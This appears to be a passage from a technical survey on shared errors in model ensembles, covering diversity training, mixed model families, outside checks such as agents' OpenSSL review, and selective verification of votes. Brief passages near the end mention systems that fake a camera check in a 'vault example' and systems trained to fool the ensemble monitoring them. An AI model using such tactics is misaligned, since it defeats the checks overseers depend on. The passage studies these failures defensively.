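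Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. Suppose colour and shape both match the label in every training example, and the first model has learned colour. If the unlabelled inputs contain the combinations of colour and shape missing from training, the second model learns shape and ignores colour. The two models would therefore disagree on a blue 2, which the models that relied on colour in an earlier example all misclassified.

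The next table gives test accuracy for a normally trained model and for the better of two D-BAT models. The unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images.

| Dataset | Normal training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour gives the label in training | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| A digit joined to a picture of clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| A digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% |
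| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Household and office objects in a new style of image | 50.4% | 51.1% |

These accuracies also put an upper limit on the shared-error floor, because a unanimous error requires both models to be wrong. On the cars and trucks, the floor of the D-BAT pair is at most 26.7%. Two normally trained models that both read only the digit would be wrong together on about half the images. The gain depended on what the unlabelled images showed. With frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks, accuracy reached only 58.0%.

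Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that a model can contradict another on every input and still use the same feature, by reversing the answer. Their method, DivDis, therefore trains members to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled inputs, so that knowing one member's answer doesn't help predict another's. It also keeps each member's mix of answers close to an expected mix, since a member that always gave the same answer would count as independent. People then label a few of the inputs on which the members disagree most, and the method keeps the member that gets the most of them right.

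Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. An ordinary ensemble of two models had 34.8% accuracy on its worst group. Using labels to pick the better model raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because neither had learned to use the bird's features. DivDis reached 82.4%. On photographs of faces, DivDis reached only 55.0% on the worst group, while an older method reached 81.1% when tuned on that group's accuracy.

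### What forced disagreement costs

Both methods need suitable unlabelled data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the spurious feature gave the right answer in that data. D-BAT worked best when the feature was always wrong, and DivDis when it was right half the time. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. In a simple example, they prove that if the feature is right half the time, D-BAT's second model just reverses the first. Such a pair would never make a unanimous error on the unlabelled inputs, but only because it would disagree on every one, so its disagreement would carry no information.

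Changing the network's design or pretraining from the best choice to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and adding members didn't recover the loss. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's best member classified 57.1% of the worst group correctly whether the ensemble had two members or five. Benoit and colleagues also prove that, for n inputs with two classes, there can be 2n − 1 models that agree pairwise on at most half of the inputs, yet none does better than guessing. Diversity alone therefore doesn't ensure that an ensemble contains a correct member.

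Training members to disagree also pushes them away from right answers. Suppose two members each give the right class a probability of 99%, and a reward for disagreement pushes one of them down to 60%. The averaged probability drops to 79.5%, and the ensemble's log loss rises from 0.01 to 0.23. Large networks are confident and right on most inputs, so most of the pressure to disagree applies to answers that are already right. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, found this in nearly 600 ensembles trained with rewards or penalties for disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved ensembles of very small networks but worsened ensembles of larger ones, while penalizing it did the larger ones little harm.

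Abe and colleagues applied the pressure to disagree to the training examples. D-BAT and DivDis apply it only to unlabelled inputs, which avoids much of the damage. In one of Pagliardini and colleagues' tests, D-BAT lowered an ensemble's accuracy on familiar images only from 92% to 91.2%. Most of its confidence scores on unfamiliar images fell below 0.7, whereas many of the ordinary ensemble's were above 0.9. But unlabelled data collected in use also contains ordinary inputs that the first model got right, and a second model that disagrees on those will be wrong. D-BAT can also fail if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are easy to tell apart, because the second model can then copy the first on familiar inputs and contradict it on unfamiliar ones without learning a new feature.

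Later work tries to reduce these requirements. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) needs no separate set of unfamiliar inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), which works with satellite and aerial images, creates unfamiliar inputs by blurring about 30% of the training images. Its members learn the correct labels of the clean images and are trained to differ on the blurred ones. These members may learn to disagree about blurred images but still agree about some other unfamiliar input. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) rewards members for assigning different probabilities only to each member's most likely class, because a broader reward might be satisfied in meaningless ways.

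### Models from different places

Instead of training for differences, a builder can choose models that already differ, but much of the correlation remains. Liu measured a correlation of 0.47 between models of different families. At that level, an ensemble of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.1 independent models.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which model to add. Suppose an existing model gets 10% of two-choice questions wrong, and we can add one of two other models.

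| Model to add | Its errors | Errors shared with the first model | Questions flagged | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6.4% |
| Weaker | 20% | 4% | 22% | 5.1% |

The weaker model finds more of the first model's errors but flags nearly four times as many questions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) accounts for such overlaps when choosing members. It treats each model's errors as the product of a factor common to all the models and a factor specific to that model.

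Abe and colleagues formed over 1,000 ensembles from 304 networks and found that mixing designs made the combined answer slightly more accurate, while using stronger networks helped much more, even though the stronger ones disagreed less. A builder who wants to use disagreement as a warning may still reasonably prefer mixed designs.

A model from another developer can catch mistakes that related models miss. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used teams of AI agents, mostly Claude models, to look for flaws in widely used software. In one project, OpenAI's Codex found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the Claude reviewers had approved, along with three bugs they had missed. Across the whole campaign, the reviewer from another model family made only about five of the roughly 135 rejections, but it came last, after the other reviewers had removed most of the bad findings. The activations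 of a second model, described earlier, are another way to use differences between models.

### Checks outside the models

Manrique and colleagues conclude from their tests on Colombian law that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding (tying answers to source material), not from consensus. A source document, a measurement or a program's output can contradict an answer even when every model agrees on it.

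In Agarwal's clearest example, his agents reported a padding oracle in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. A padding oracle lets an attacker learn from a program's responses whether a tampered message decrypted to the expected format, and so recover the secret bit by bit. More than 80 agents worked on the project, and all ten assigned to review this finding confirmed it. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have learned nothing.

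The reviewers all assumed that a message in the expected format must yield the real key. The original message does, but a tampered one yields a wrong key, which fails a later check just as a badly formatted message does.

A reviewer that hasn't seen the original reasoning can sometimes find a shared error without running anything. In a study of how wolfSSL, another encryption library, erases private keys from memory, three agents read the same specification and all got the byte order wrong. Byte order is the order in which a computer stores the parts of a number, and reading them backwards gives a different number. A reviewer that started without the agents' reasoning noticed the shared mistake. This is an anecdote from one person's project. The reviewer was also a more capable model, and Agarwal did not test whether its fresh context or its ability made the difference.

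Agents can also wrongly agree that there is no problem. In one case, they unanimously dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a file of at least 174 MB, too large for an attacker to plausibly deliver. An agent given the different task of searching for smaller triggers found one of 4.8 KB, and the flaw entered the public register of security vulnerabilities.

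In work on the C++ programming language, a document exposed an error that several related agents shared. The agents had confirmed a supposed defect in the language standard that was a deliberate choice, recorded only in a list of changes between two drafts of a proposal. Agarwal also ran 587 test programs through several compilers to find where they disagreed, and compared the results with the text of the standard.

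A test can be wrong too. One of Agarwal's tests seemed to confirm a leak in wolfSSL but had detected a value that the test itself computed. If the models that made an error also write the test, they may build the error into it. Formal proof has a similar weakness. A proof checker verifies every step by fixed rules, regardless of the models' answers, but someone has to state what to prove. Three agents with the wrong byte order could produce a valid proof about the wrong number. Agarwal did not try proof checkers but lists them as a next step.

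Outside checks also fail if the system can change what the checker sees. In the vault example, the camera is the outside check, and the dangerous plans are those that fake its picture.

### Checking answers that nobody disputes

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why using limited checks on uncertain cases fails when a model has learned a spurious feature. The model is confident where the feature misleads it, so a method that requests labels only where the model is uncertain misses those errors.

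Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculates when close votes are the right ones to check for errors. Nine workers vote on a question with two answers. Normally each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases they share a failure, such as a misleading source, and each is wrong 80% or 90% of the time. The next table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how often the majority is wrong for each vote split.

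| Vote | Share of cases (80% wrong in failures) | Majority wrong | Share of cases (90% wrong in failures) | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 8.3% | 26.0% | 7.5% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 17.9% | 11.2% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 30.2% | 10.1% | 28.9% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 30.2% | 10.0% | 31.1% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 13.4% | 10.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

If each misled worker gives the shared wrong answer 80% of the time, misled workers agree as often as ordinary ones do. An eight-to-one split is equally likely in either case, so a wide margin doesn't help detect a shared failure, and 10% of unanimous answers are wrong. At 90%, misled workers agree more often than ordinary ones. They are unanimous and wrong in 39% of failures, while ordinary workers are unanimous and right in only 13% of cases, so unanimity is a sign that something may have gone wrong.

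Krishnamaneni adds a verifier that checks about a quarter of the cases, chosen in different ways. In those cases, its answer replaces the majority's, and it is wrong 2% of the time.

| Cases checked | Error left (80% wrong in failures) | Error left (90% wrong in failures) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Close votes (5–4 and 6–3) | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| The same number at random | 9.06% | 9.41% |
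| The same number, ranked by expected benefit | 7.93% | 6.73% |

With the milder failures, the ranking selects the close votes. With the severe ones, it puts all unanimous votes first, then the 5–4 votes, and the few remaining checks go to 8–1 votes. The 6–3 votes, which get most of the checks under the close-vote rule, benefit least from checking.

The verifier must not fail on the same cases as the workers. If it is always wrong when the workers are misled, checking every case in the milder version leaves an error rate of 11.80%, slightly higher than checking none.

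The votes are synthetic, and the model assumes that workers err independently except for the shared failure and that all checks cost the same. The ranking also uses error rates that a builder wouldn't know in advance, which Krishnamaneni suggests estimating from labelled cases at every vote margin. The random sample of agreed answers described earlier would provide the error rate for unanimous votes, and 300 checks would easily distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 24%.

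### Which remedy for which error

How well each remedy works depends on why the members agree. For example, training members to differ doesn't stop them from all learning a systematic label error, because they still have to fit the training labels. The last row of the table covers systems trained to score well with the ensemble.

| Why members share the error | Members trained to differ | Models from other sources | Outside check | Random checks of agreed answers |
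|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading feature | Helps if the unlabelled inputs include cases where the feature misleads | Helps if their training data lack the feature | Helps | Measure the error rate, but may miss small groups |
| Altered input | Raises the attacker's effort, but a combined attack can fool all members | Helps if the attacker doesn't know which models are used | Helps if the attacker can't alter the check too | Miss attacks that begin after the sample |
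| Unfamiliar input | Helps if the input resembles the unlabelled ones | Helps if one model has seen similar inputs | Helps, and distance from the training data can show when it is needed | Cover only the kinds of input sampled |
| Systematic label error | Doesn't help | Helps if their labels came from people with different habits | Helps | Find it if the checker doesn't share the labeller's mistake |
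| Training against the ensemble | Slows the problem at best | Slows it, but models can share a weakness | Helps, and true answers on a small share of prompts can be enough | Need repeating as training continues |
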